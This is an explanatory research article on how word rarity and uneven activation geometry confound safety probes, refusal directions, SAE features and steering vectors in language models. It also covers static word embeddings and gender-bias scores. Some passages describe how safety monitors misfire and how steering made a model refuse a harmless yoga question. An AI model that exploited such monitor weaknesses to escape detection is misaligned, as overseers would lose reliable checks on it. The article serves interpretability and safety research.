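# Word frequency and anisotropy as confounds in language-model safety features and steering vectors

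## How safety directions are found and what a confound is

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. One common method is to look for a direction, a fixed pattern across the list that grows stronger when the text has some property. Researchers have reported directions for deception, refusal, harmfulness and a model's sense that it is being tested. They use these directions to monitor models and change their behavior.

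A safety direction usually comes from comparing two sets of texts, which usually differ in more than one way. Requests for help with a crime contain different words from requests for help with homework, and some of those words are rarer. A direction labeled "harmfulness" may then respond to rare words, a topic, or a way of asking. If it does, a monitor built on it will miss harmful requests in ordinary language and flag harmless ones in unusual language.

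### From text to activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer updates a token's vector by adding information that a component called attention brings in from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that processes each token separately. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

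Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request. Most of the methods below use activations at or near that token.

### Three ways to find a direction

The contrast between harmful and harmless requests shows how the methods work. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used it to study why chat models refuse. They drew 128 harmful instructions from collections that other researchers had written for safety tests, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions. They ran both sets through a model, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted:

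$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H}\mathbf{x}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

Here $H$ is the harmful set, $B$ the harmless set, and $\mathbf{x}(t)$ the activation for request $t$ at a chosen layer and token. The result is a difference-of-means direction. Each combination of layer and token position after the instruction gives one candidate. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless requests and picked one per model. They looked for the vector that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change to the output.

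A second method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. The linear version computes

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ until the predictions match the known labels, and $\mathbf{w}$ is then the direction. Unlike a difference of means, which involves no fitting, a probe gives weight to whatever helps it classify the training examples.

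The third method starts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. As *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sets out, it turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer vector $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from it. Training minimises the squared error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$ between the original and the rebuilt version while it keeps the number of active units low. Each unit is an SAE feature. Nobody tells the autoencoder about harm, so researchers have to find the relevant features afterwards, and they often do it by contrast:

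$$s_i = \operatorname{mean}_{H} f_i \; - \; \operatorname{mean}_{B} f_i$$

*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) scores features in this way, then sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the largest. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examines one layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful. It keeps every feature whose averages on the harmful and harmless prompts differ by more than 0.1, which leaves 25 features that are more active on the harmful prompts and 50 that are more active on the harmless ones. This is again a difference of averages, now taken one feature at a time, and the method keeps any feature that passes the threshold, regardless of what in the text activates it.

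With a direction in hand, researchers can also write to the model. Steering adds a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations while the model runs:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value reverses its direction. When Arditi and colleagues added their vector to the activations of Gemma 7B IT, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga can be dangerous.

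### What else differs between the two sets

A confound is something that differs between the two sets of examples along with the property of interest and could produce the same result. Averaging over many requests reduces random variation within each set but preserves consistent differences between the sets, including confounds.

Arditi and colleagues print five requests from each of their training sets, and even these ten show several such differences. The harmful requests concern break-ins, assault, phishing, computer viruses and cheating in exams, while the harmless ones concern grammar, college, sleep and a Memorial Day speech. Three of the harmful requests contain "how to", and none of the harmless ones do. Two of the harmless requests quote a sentence for the model to work on. The harmful requests average about 13 words and the harmless ones 10. Words such as "phishing", "trespass"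 and "infects" are also rarer in ordinary English than "sleep", "college" or "sentence".

Controlling for a word's rarity requires measuring it. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the word's share of a large body of text. In base 10, a word that makes up one in a thousand words scores 3, and one that makes up one in a million scores 6. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) points out that such figures are always estimates from some reference corpus, so it uses two estimates, one from wordfreq, a software library that pools several large sources, and one specific to the language model under study. The choice of corpus matters because a word can be rare in general English but common in a particular model's training data.

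*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested the full sets of Arditi and colleagues' harmful and harmless instructions with a surface baseline, a classifier that uses only the text. Word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.993, and length reached 0.799. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). These results don't show which cue a model-based direction picks up. Some of the words are also fair evidence of harm, since a request to build a bomb will normally contain the word "bomb". But because word counts separate the two sets so well, near-perfect separation by a direction is very little evidence that it captures meaning.

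### Four claims that are easy to run together

Papers on safety directions tend to move between four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The separation claim is that activations for harmful and harmless requests fall on different sides of a threshold along the direction. Anyone can check this on the examples at hand, and no confound can make it false there, but it may still fail on new examples.

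The content claim is that the direction separates the examples because they differ in harmfulness. A frequency confound affects this claim first, since a direction that tracks rare words would separate these sets equally well. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes with over 98% accuracy still flagged most requests as malicious after rewrites like changing "bomb" to "bread".

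The effect claim is that adding the vector changes the model's behaviour. A confound does not undermine this claim either, because we can observe whether the model refuses the yoga question regardless of what the vector encodes.

The specificity claim is that the behaviour changes because the vector carries the concept in question, and that a comparable push without that concept would not have the same effect. Frequency threatens this claim too, because a vector that mixes harmfulness with word rarity could get part of its effect from rarity. A large enough push in almost any direction can also disturb a model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore measures specificity separately from effect size, by comparing steering vectors with null directions, which are vectors built without the concept.

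When the effect claim holds, people often accept the content claim without enough evidence. Arditi and colleagues are careful not to do this. They call "refusal direction" a functional description and allow that their vectors could represent "harm" or "danger" instead, or nothing with a simple name. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they are distinct, which is another reason to be careful about the name.

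### Destroying the meaning and keeping the rest

As a control for the content claim, researchers can remove the meaning from the task, keep everything else the same, and run the same method again. Any part of the result that remains did not depend on the meaning.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) contains the best-known version of this idea. Researchers had trained probes to predict each word's part of speech (one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb) from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. The probes were very accurate. That could mean that ELMo represents parts of speech, or merely that a probe can identify each word and memorise its usual tag.

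Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, sampled at the rates at which real tags occur. If "ran" gets the adjective tag, every "ran" in the corpus counts as an adjective. The tags no longer depend on grammar, but the words, their frequencies and the activations are unchanged. A probe can therefore succeed only by recognising words and recalling their tags. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

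| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. The control shows that the larger network can memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it learns real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), which had suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe relied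 on it, a confound that accuracy alone did not reveal.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random tag creates a task that is unlike anything in natural language and rather trivial, since a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it for every word seen in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the probes run on a model with random weights, so the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than as an absolute score.

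For a difference of means the recipe needs some adjustment, because nothing is fitted and memorisation is not the worry. Noël's version keeps the estimator, the prompts and the choice of layers, and scrambles only the labels. Where the examples come in pairs $(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_i)$, each pair's difference gets a random sign:

$$\mathbf{d}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(\mathbf{a}_i - \mathbf{b}_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

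Repeating this many times shows what score a direction without content can reach. Noël tried 11 combinations of model and concept, covering refusal and the awareness of being tested, and the real direction beat that baseline by two standard deviations in only 3. The refusal scores were already close to the maximum, which left little room for a margin over the baseline, so the count makes the refusal directions look worse than they are.

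Comparing a direction with ones found from scrambled labels can't rule out word frequency as a confound. Randomly mixing harmful and harmless requests removes the average difference in word rarity between the two groups, along with the difference in harm. A direction that outperforms its scrambled versions has therefore picked up something that correlates with the labels, which could still be rarity. Scrambling does preserve the uneven spread of the activations (anisotropy), so it is a reasonable check on that. A test for frequency has to vary harm while holding rarity constant, or vary rarity while holding harm constant.

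### When frequency is part of the computation

Finding word frequency in a direction with such a test does not show that the direction is an artifact. A language model has to assign probabilities to words, so it needs some record of how common they are. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) varies the rarity of words in grammatical test sentences and measures the probability that models assign to those sentences. In every base model tested (one without chat training), the probability per word falls steadily as the words get rarer, with rank correlations of 0.979 to 0.993 between frequency and likelihood.

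Refusal also depends on vocabulary. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took prompts that eight chat models had answered and appended a harm-related word that had no role in the request. Refusal rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. They also reversed the usual control by changing a word while keeping the meaning. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, replacing one influential word with a harmless-sounding synonym cut refusal by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2. A direction that responds to single words therefore reflects a real part of how these models come to refuse or answer.

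Vocabulary involves more than word frequency. The words that lowered refusal most in one of their models include "sardonic", "whimsical" and "shakespearean". None of these is common, so rarity alone cannot explain the ranking. To build their direction, Zhang and colleagues compared each harm word with a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" with "garden". Controlling for frequency would require a neutral word as rare as the harm word.

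A direction that partly encodes word frequency may reflect a difference between the example sets that plays no part in the model's refusals. It will then mislead as soon as the examples change. Alternatively, the model may respond to the wording, in which case the direction correctly captures what the model responds to, but "harmfulness" is the wrong name for it. Distinguishing these cases requires an experiment that changes the wording, keeps the request the same, and tests whether the model's behaviour changes.

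## Word frequency in static word embeddings

The cleanest test for a frequency confound would be to make a word rarer or more common without changing its meaning and check whether the direction changes. With a large language model, this would require retraining the whole model for each test, which is far too expensive. It is easy with static word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. A desktop computer can train these vectors on all of English Wikipedia, so researchers can edit the text, retrain and compare the results. Much of the early evidence about frequency comes from such experiments.

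### How a word gets its vector

Static embeddings are based on the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. "Coffee" and "tea" both occur near "cup" and "drink", so they should get similar vectors. The best-known program, word2vec, slides a window through a large body of text (a corpus) and records which words occur together. One of its two methods, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives each word a vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a second vector $\mathbf{c}$ for its role as a neighbour. Training raises the product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}$ for pairs that occur together. For each of these pairs, it also draws $k$ random words as false neighbours and lowers the product for those.

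Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this procedure leads. For a single pair of words, training maximises

$$\ell(w,c) = \#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}) \; + \; k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})$$

where $\#$ counts occurrences, $|D|$ is the number of word pairs in the corpus and $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in a probe. The first term grows with the number of times the two words really met, and the second with the number of meetings expected by chance. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

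$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k$$

The first logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance, given each word's own count. If "coffee" became twice as common in the same kinds of sentences, $\#(w,c)$ and $\#(w)$ would both double and the PMI would hardly change. In theory, a word's frequency should therefore not affect its vector.

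The theory assumes vectors long enough to fit every pair separately. Levy and Goldberg's corpus had 189,533 different words, which makes about 36 billion pairs, and vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers cannot fit them all. Because every occurrence of a pair adds to the objective, training fits frequent pairs closely and leaves larger errors on rare ones. Their trained skip-gram vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 6% to 39%, depending on the settings. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (Fan, 2026) reports a similar gap in a small experiment with 100-number vectors, where the product rose by only 0.70 for each unit of PMI instead of the predicted 1.

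Rare words also give noisy counts. According to Fan's derivation, the variance of a PMI estimate is roughly one divided by the number of times the pair occurs, as long as each word is much more common than the pair. The standard error is therefore about 0.5 for a pair seen four times and about 0.05 for one seen 400 times. Skip-gram adjusts a word's vector only when the word occurs, so a rare word's vector stays closer to its random starting point.

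### One meaning at several frequencies

Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, separated frequency from meaning by rewriting the corpus. In 482 million words of Wikipedia, they replaced every occurrence of nine words, including "the" and "squad", with invented words. About half the occurrences of "squad" became SQUAD_1, a quarter SQUAD_2, an eighth SQUAD_3 and so on. The invented words for "squad" all appear in the same kinds of sentences, so they differ only in frequency. Wilson and Schakel then trained vectors with the word2vec method that predicts a word from the words around it.

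The more common versions of a word got longer vectors, and the direction of the vectors also shifted steadily from the most common version to the rarest. Researchers usually compare words by cosine similarity, which ignores length (it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles) but is still affected by the shift in direction. Dividing each vector by its length therefore doesn't control for frequency. Wilson and Schakel also discuss a similar result, in which a simple classifier could tell very rare words from all others by direction alone.

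A second experiment held frequency fixed and scattered extra copies of a word at random through the text. The more random contexts a word had, the shorter its vector became. A long vector can therefore belong to either a common word or one with distinctive contexts.

They also inserted a meaningless word, VOID, at random throughout the corpus. Its vector kept a length of about 2.5, although it might be expected to shrink to zero. Levy and Goldberg's formula describes skip-gram, but it suggests one reason. A word scattered at random has a PMI of 0 with every context, which leaves a target of $-\log k$, or about −1.6 with the five false neighbours that Wilson and Schakel used. A vector of zeros could not reach that target. Cosine similarity measures angles at the origin, so any offset that words share counts as similarity between them.

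### Frequent words as neighbours

Frequency affects a word's neighbours too. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, report a power law for it. Rank all words from the most common (rank 1) downwards, and the average rank of a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours is then roughly

$$\text{neighbour rank} \approx 1000 \times (\text{word rank})^{0.17}$$

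They conclude that words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings warrant. The formula supports only the weaker claim that rarer words tend to have somewhat rarer neighbours. It gives an average neighbour rank of about 1,500 for a word at rank 10 and about 7,100 for a word at rank 100,000. A ten-thousandfold difference in rank therefore changes the average neighbour rank less than fivefold, and the rare word's neighbours are on average far more common than the word itself.

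The measurement behind the formula was also narrower than this wording suggests. It used one type of embedding and the words from one similarity test, and it averaged the frequency ranks of the neighbours at each position in the words' neighbour lists. More common words tended to appear nearer the top. This is evidence that common words act as what Faruqui and colleagues call hubs, vectors that lie close to many others, but it doesn't directly show that words of equal frequency lie close to each other.

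### Shuffling Wikipedia

Common words might have similar vectors because their meanings are more alike. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*. They trained 300-dimensional vectors on the April 2021 English Wikipedia, about 1.2 billion words, using three methods: skip-gram, GloVe (which fits vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts) and FastText (which also uses pieces of words). They then sorted the vocabulary into frequency bands. For every combination of bands, they drew 500 random word pairs and averaged their cosine similarities.

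With all three methods, pairs of frequent words were more similar than pairs from any other combination of frequency bands. Only GloVe also produced the pattern Faruqui and colleagues had described, with moderate to high similarity between words in the same band and low similarity between words in distant bands.

Valentini and colleagues then shuffled all the words in the corpus and trained new vectors on the result. Shuffling preserves each word's count but makes its neighbours random, so a method can't learn meaning from them. Average similarity still varied between combinations of frequency bands, so frequency itself had an influence. Words with more than about 10,000 occurrences remained highly similar to one another under all three methods, and similarity fell off in different ways for other combinations.

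They also looked at the overall shape of the space with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. On the original Wikipedia, the top two components lined up closely with frequency. This trend was stronger on the shuffled text, where words of different frequencies occupied separate regions.

The PMI formula helps to explain this. In shuffled text every pair has an expected PMI of 0, so all words should end up with the same vector. Frequent words have enough data to get close to that vector, but rare words have only a few accidental neighbours each, so their vectors scatter. Snapshots of the skip-gram vectors during training fit this account. After one pass through the text the rare words still resembled one another, probably because their vectors had hardly moved from their starting points, and frequency became more prominent with each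 further pass.

The same qualitative pattern appeared in four more shuffles and with a similarity measure based on distance instead of angle. Valentini and colleagues also tried 78 combinations of training settings, such as the window size and the number of false neighbours. For each combination, they measured how far the similarities departed from a flat pattern and compared that with the departure after randomly reassigning the similarity values among the word pairs. They found an effect of frequency in all 78 combinations.

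The experiment shows that frequency alone can produce the pattern. It is harder to tell how much of the pattern in ordinary Wikipedia comes from frequency, because frequency has a stronger effect in a text without meaning, where meaning cannot also affect the embeddings.

### A gender score that depends on how often "he" occurs

Social scientists use static embeddings to measure stereotypes in large bodies of text. A common score for a word $x$ is its similarity to "she" minus its similarity to "he":

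$$\text{bias}(x) = \cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{she}) - \cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{he}) = \hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot(\widehat{\mathbf{she}} - \widehat{\mathbf{he}})$$

A hat marks a vector scaled to length 1. The right-hand side shows that the score is a projection onto a difference direction, which is built like a difference-of-means direction but with one example on each side.

*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) scored the vocabulary of a Wikipedia corpus for gender bias, using lists of eight female and eight male words. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million times. Frequent words scored as male on average with both skip-gram and GloVe, and rare words scored as female with GloVe. The male score still rose with frequency on five shuffled copies of the corpus, where no word can have a gender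 association, and the effect was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences.

The same team tried a score that uses word counts instead of vectors. It is the logarithm of a ratio, which divides how likely a word is to appear near the female words by how likely it is to appear near the male ones. This score leaned slightly towards male but showed no clear dependence on frequency, on real or shuffled text, so the embedding had added that pattern. However, the count-based score is noisy for rare words and does not account for different words having the same meaning.

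Valentini, Sosa and colleagues tested the difference direction more directly by deleting random sentences that contained "he" until its count fell from about $10^{7}$ to $10^{6}$, then $10^{5}$, then $10^{4}$. Because the deletions were random, "he" kept the same mix of contexts. The count of "she" barely changed, from $10^{6.55}$ to $10^{6.52}$. After each cut, they retrained the vectors and scored 4,384 words that had human ratings of gender association.

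| Method | Effect on the scores as "he" becomes rarer |
|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Frequent words move towards female; the rest stay about the same |
| FastText | Words of all frequencies move towards female, until every word scores as female |
| GloVe | Frequent words move towards female and rare words towards male |

With FastText, the sign of a word's gender score becomes meaningless, although the ranking of words by score could still be informative. With GloVe, the ranking changes too. Once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". A researcher who looked only at that embedding would draw false conclusions about how Wikipedia portrays men and women.

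Deleting sentences also makes the other words in them less frequent. To limit this effect, Valentini and colleagues excluded any word that moved to a different frequency band. Similar experiments with "African" and "European", and with "rich" and "poor", gave much the same results. Making "she" rarer instead of "he" also distorted the scores, but FastText behaved differently than it had with "he", which they do not explain.

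They suggest choosing comparison words with similar average frequencies, so that frequency doesn't systematically push the difference between the two similarities in one direction. Another option is to duplicate documents before training until the two sets of words are equally common. Both methods become difficult when each set contains many words.

### Removing the shared parts

An early remedy leaves the training alone and edits the finished vectors. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, observed that the vectors of all words share a large common offset and that, even without it, a few directions account for much of the variation. The top two of these directions encode frequency to a considerable extent. Their procedure first subtracts the average vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ of the whole vocabulary, then finds the principal components $\mathbf{u}_1, \mathbf{u}_2, \ldots$ and removes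 the first $D$ of them:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}} = \mathbf{v} - \boldsymbol{\mu}, \qquad \mathbf{v}' = \tilde{\mathbf{v}} - \sum_{i=1}^{D} (\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{v}})\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

The recommended $D$ is about one hundredth of the vector's length, or three components for a 300-number vector. The edited vectors were better at judging word similarity and sorting words into categories. The gain on analogies (man is to king as woman is to what?) was small, because solving an analogy already involves subtracting one word's vector from another's, which largely cancels the parts they share.

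The procedure removes everything along the top components. These encode frequency but may also encode some meaning, which would be lost too. The better scores suggest that the removal helped more than it hurt on the tasks Mu and Viswanath tried.

Hard Debias estimates a gender direction from ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "girl" and "boy", and removes it from words that should be neutral, such as "doctor". Gender remained easy to recover afterwards, and in *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected that word frequency was distorting the estimated direction. To test this, they duplicated every sentence containing "boy" in the corpus, retrained GloVe and compared the difference vectors. The length of the boy–girl vector changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman. The angles between the boy–girl vector and the other gender difference vectors also changed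 more than the angles among those other vectors. Changing the frequency of "daughter" had a similar effect.

These shifts are modest. The pair whose words were not targeted changed by 1.8%, which roughly indicates how much a difference vector moves for other reasons, including the retraining itself. But doubling a word's count is also a much milder intervention than the thousandfold cut in "he".

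Double-Hard Debias removes one principal component before it removes the gender direction. To choose the component, it removes each candidate in turn, applies Hard Debias, and clusters the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups without using the gender labels. It then drops the component whose removal makes the groups match gender least well. The percentages below show how often the groups matched gender, so 50% would mean that clustering detected no remaining gender information.

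| GloVe vectors | Top 100 words | Top 500 words | Top 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Hard Debias | 59.0 | 62.1 | 68.1 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 51.5 | 55.5 | 59.5 |

The extra step also reduced bias in working out which person a pronoun refers to. For one type of sentence, the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical examples was about 29 points with the original vectors, 10.4 with a strict form of Hard Debias and 7.7 with the new method. Accuracy on analogies hardly fell. But on one standard measure of the link between gender and career or family words, the new method scored 1.53, barely better than Hard Debias at 1.55.

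These results show that one strong component interferes with removing gender. They don't establish that the component encodes frequency, because the method selects it by its effect on the clusters without measuring its relation to word counts. In GloVe it was the second component, which fits Mu and Viswanath's finding about the top two components. In word2vec it was the eighth, so the frequency interpretation there is mostly an assumption.

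### From single words to whole requests

Word frequency can distort any direction made by subtracting vectors, just as it can distort the gender score. If one side's examples contain rarer words and the vectors encode rarity, the difference will encode rarity too. Zhang and colleagues did not match their pairs of harm words and neutral words for frequency, so these pairs are open to the same distortion as "he" and "she".

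The size of the frequency effect in static embeddings does not carry over to a transformer's activations. A static embedding gives each word one vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about money. A transformer's activations also reflect the surrounding text, and a safety direction usually comes from activations at the end of a whole request. A request also has no single frequency, and could count as rare because of its average word, its rarest word or an unusual combination of common words. However, static embeddings and language models both learn from which words occur together. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces part of how language models arrange categories of words to co-occurrence statistics.

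The controls also need to change. A language model trained on shuffled text would never learn to refuse or deceive, so there would be no safety direction to compare. Shuffling the words of the test requests takes little compute, but it is not an equivalent control. In the Wikipedia experiment, shuffling destroyed meaning because the vectors were learned only from the shuffled text, whereas a trained model still represents the meaning of "bomb" in a scrambled sentence. Matching the two sets of examples for word frequency transfers more directly and needs no retraining, although it is harder for whole requests than for single words.

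## Frequency and anisotropy inside transformers

Like static word vectors, transformer activations share a common offset and vary much more along some directions than others. This unevenness is called anisotropy, and it is often stronger in transformers. Word frequency is only one of its possible causes. How much frequency information a safety direction picks up depends partly on where in the model that information is located.

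### Measuring an uneven space

Any activation splits into the average over many tokens and a remainder:

$$\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tilde{\mathbf{x}}$$

In a perfectly even (isotropic) space, the offset $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is zero and the remainders vary equally in every direction. Real activations break both conditions.

Anisotropy is usually measured as the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen tokens, which is 0 in an isotropic space. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured it in the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 and found values above zero in nearly every layer. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. A raw similarity score means little unless it is compared with this average. If the same word in two sentences scores 0.95 while random pairs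 average 0.99, its two activations are less alike than those of two random words typically are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random-pair average from each score.

This measure detects the offset but can miss the unequal variance. For independently drawn tokens whose activations have similar lengths, it is roughly

$$\text{mean cosine} \approx \frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 + V}$$

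where $V$ is the total variance around the average. A space without an offset scores 0 even if nearly all its variation lies along a single line.

The offset can also come from very few coordinates, the individual numbers that make up an activation. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured each coordinate's average contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia, in four models with 768 coordinates per activation. They then removed the coordinate with the largest contribution and checked how much of the variation in cosine similarity the other 767 could explain.

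| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variation explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% |

GPT-2's top coordinate is large but fairly constant, so it raises every similarity by about the same amount and mostly doesn't change the ranking of pairs. BERT's top coordinate is large and also varies a great deal, so removing it changes which token pairs look similar. Removing GPT-2's top three coordinates has a similar effect, leaving only 23% of the variation explained. These coordinates correlate strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the activations by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. After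 this step, similarities agreed better with human judgements.

A high mean cosine can come from many coordinates or mostly from one. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) compared two multilingual models using activations averaged over whole sentences. In layer 8 of XLM-R, one coordinate contributed 0.77 of a mean cosine of 0.92. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, the mean was 0.61 and no coordinate contributed more than 0.03.

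### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

According to an early explanation, word frequency causes anisotropy. Each training step lowers the probability of every token except the correct one. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so training keeps pushing their vectors in the same direction, and the whole set of vectors drifts away from the origin.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare tokens are the only cause of anisotropy. If so, models that read and predict single characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic than other language models, but they were at least as anisotropic. Transformers trained on speech had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most transformers trained on images were anisotropic in some layers, while most convolutional image networks were not. Even an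 untrained transformer block made its inputs slightly more similar to one another. Godey and colleagues also found that, as BERT trains, the vectors that attention compares become more aligned as attention concentrates on fewer tokens.

These results rule out rare tokens as the only cause. Calling anisotropy "inherent" to transformers is still too strong, because two of the image transformers, MiT and ViT, had little or none. Language models also differ widely. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) describes the open Pythia models as less anisotropic than other transformers, though significantly more so than state-space models, an alternative architecture. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent large models and finds that the embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B are about 60 times more anisotropic than those of the next most anisotropic model. Researchers therefore have to measure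 anisotropy in the particular model they are studying.

Word frequency remains a likely contributor to anisotropy. In multilingual BERT, Hämmerl and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.49 for English and 0.69 for Swahili, and across six languages the mean tended to be higher for those with less training data. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked each token's input vector across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, more frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions (a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance). The pattern was weak or absent in two sizes of EuroBERT, with correlations of −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues suggest that one reason may be EuroBERT's training data, which balance languages more evenly.

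### A fixed bonus for common words

The prediction head is the last step of a language model. It normalises the final activation, giving a vector $\mathbf{h}$, and compares it with one output vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 the normalisation also adds a learned bias vector $\mathbf{b}$, so the score (logit) of token $i$ is

$$\text{logit}_i = \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i + \mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i$$

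The second term does not depend on the text, so it gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that this bonus rises with word frequency. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between $\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i$ and a word's frequency in the training text was 0.78. Deleting $\mathbf{b}$ from BERT and GPT-2 made common words less likely and rare words more likely in the models' average predictions over 5,000 passages. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average prediction and the word frequencies in the corpus, which is 0 when the two match, rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small and from 0.20 to 0.39 in BERT base, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the two largest GPT-2 models. Larger models must therefore keep most of their frequency information elsewhere.

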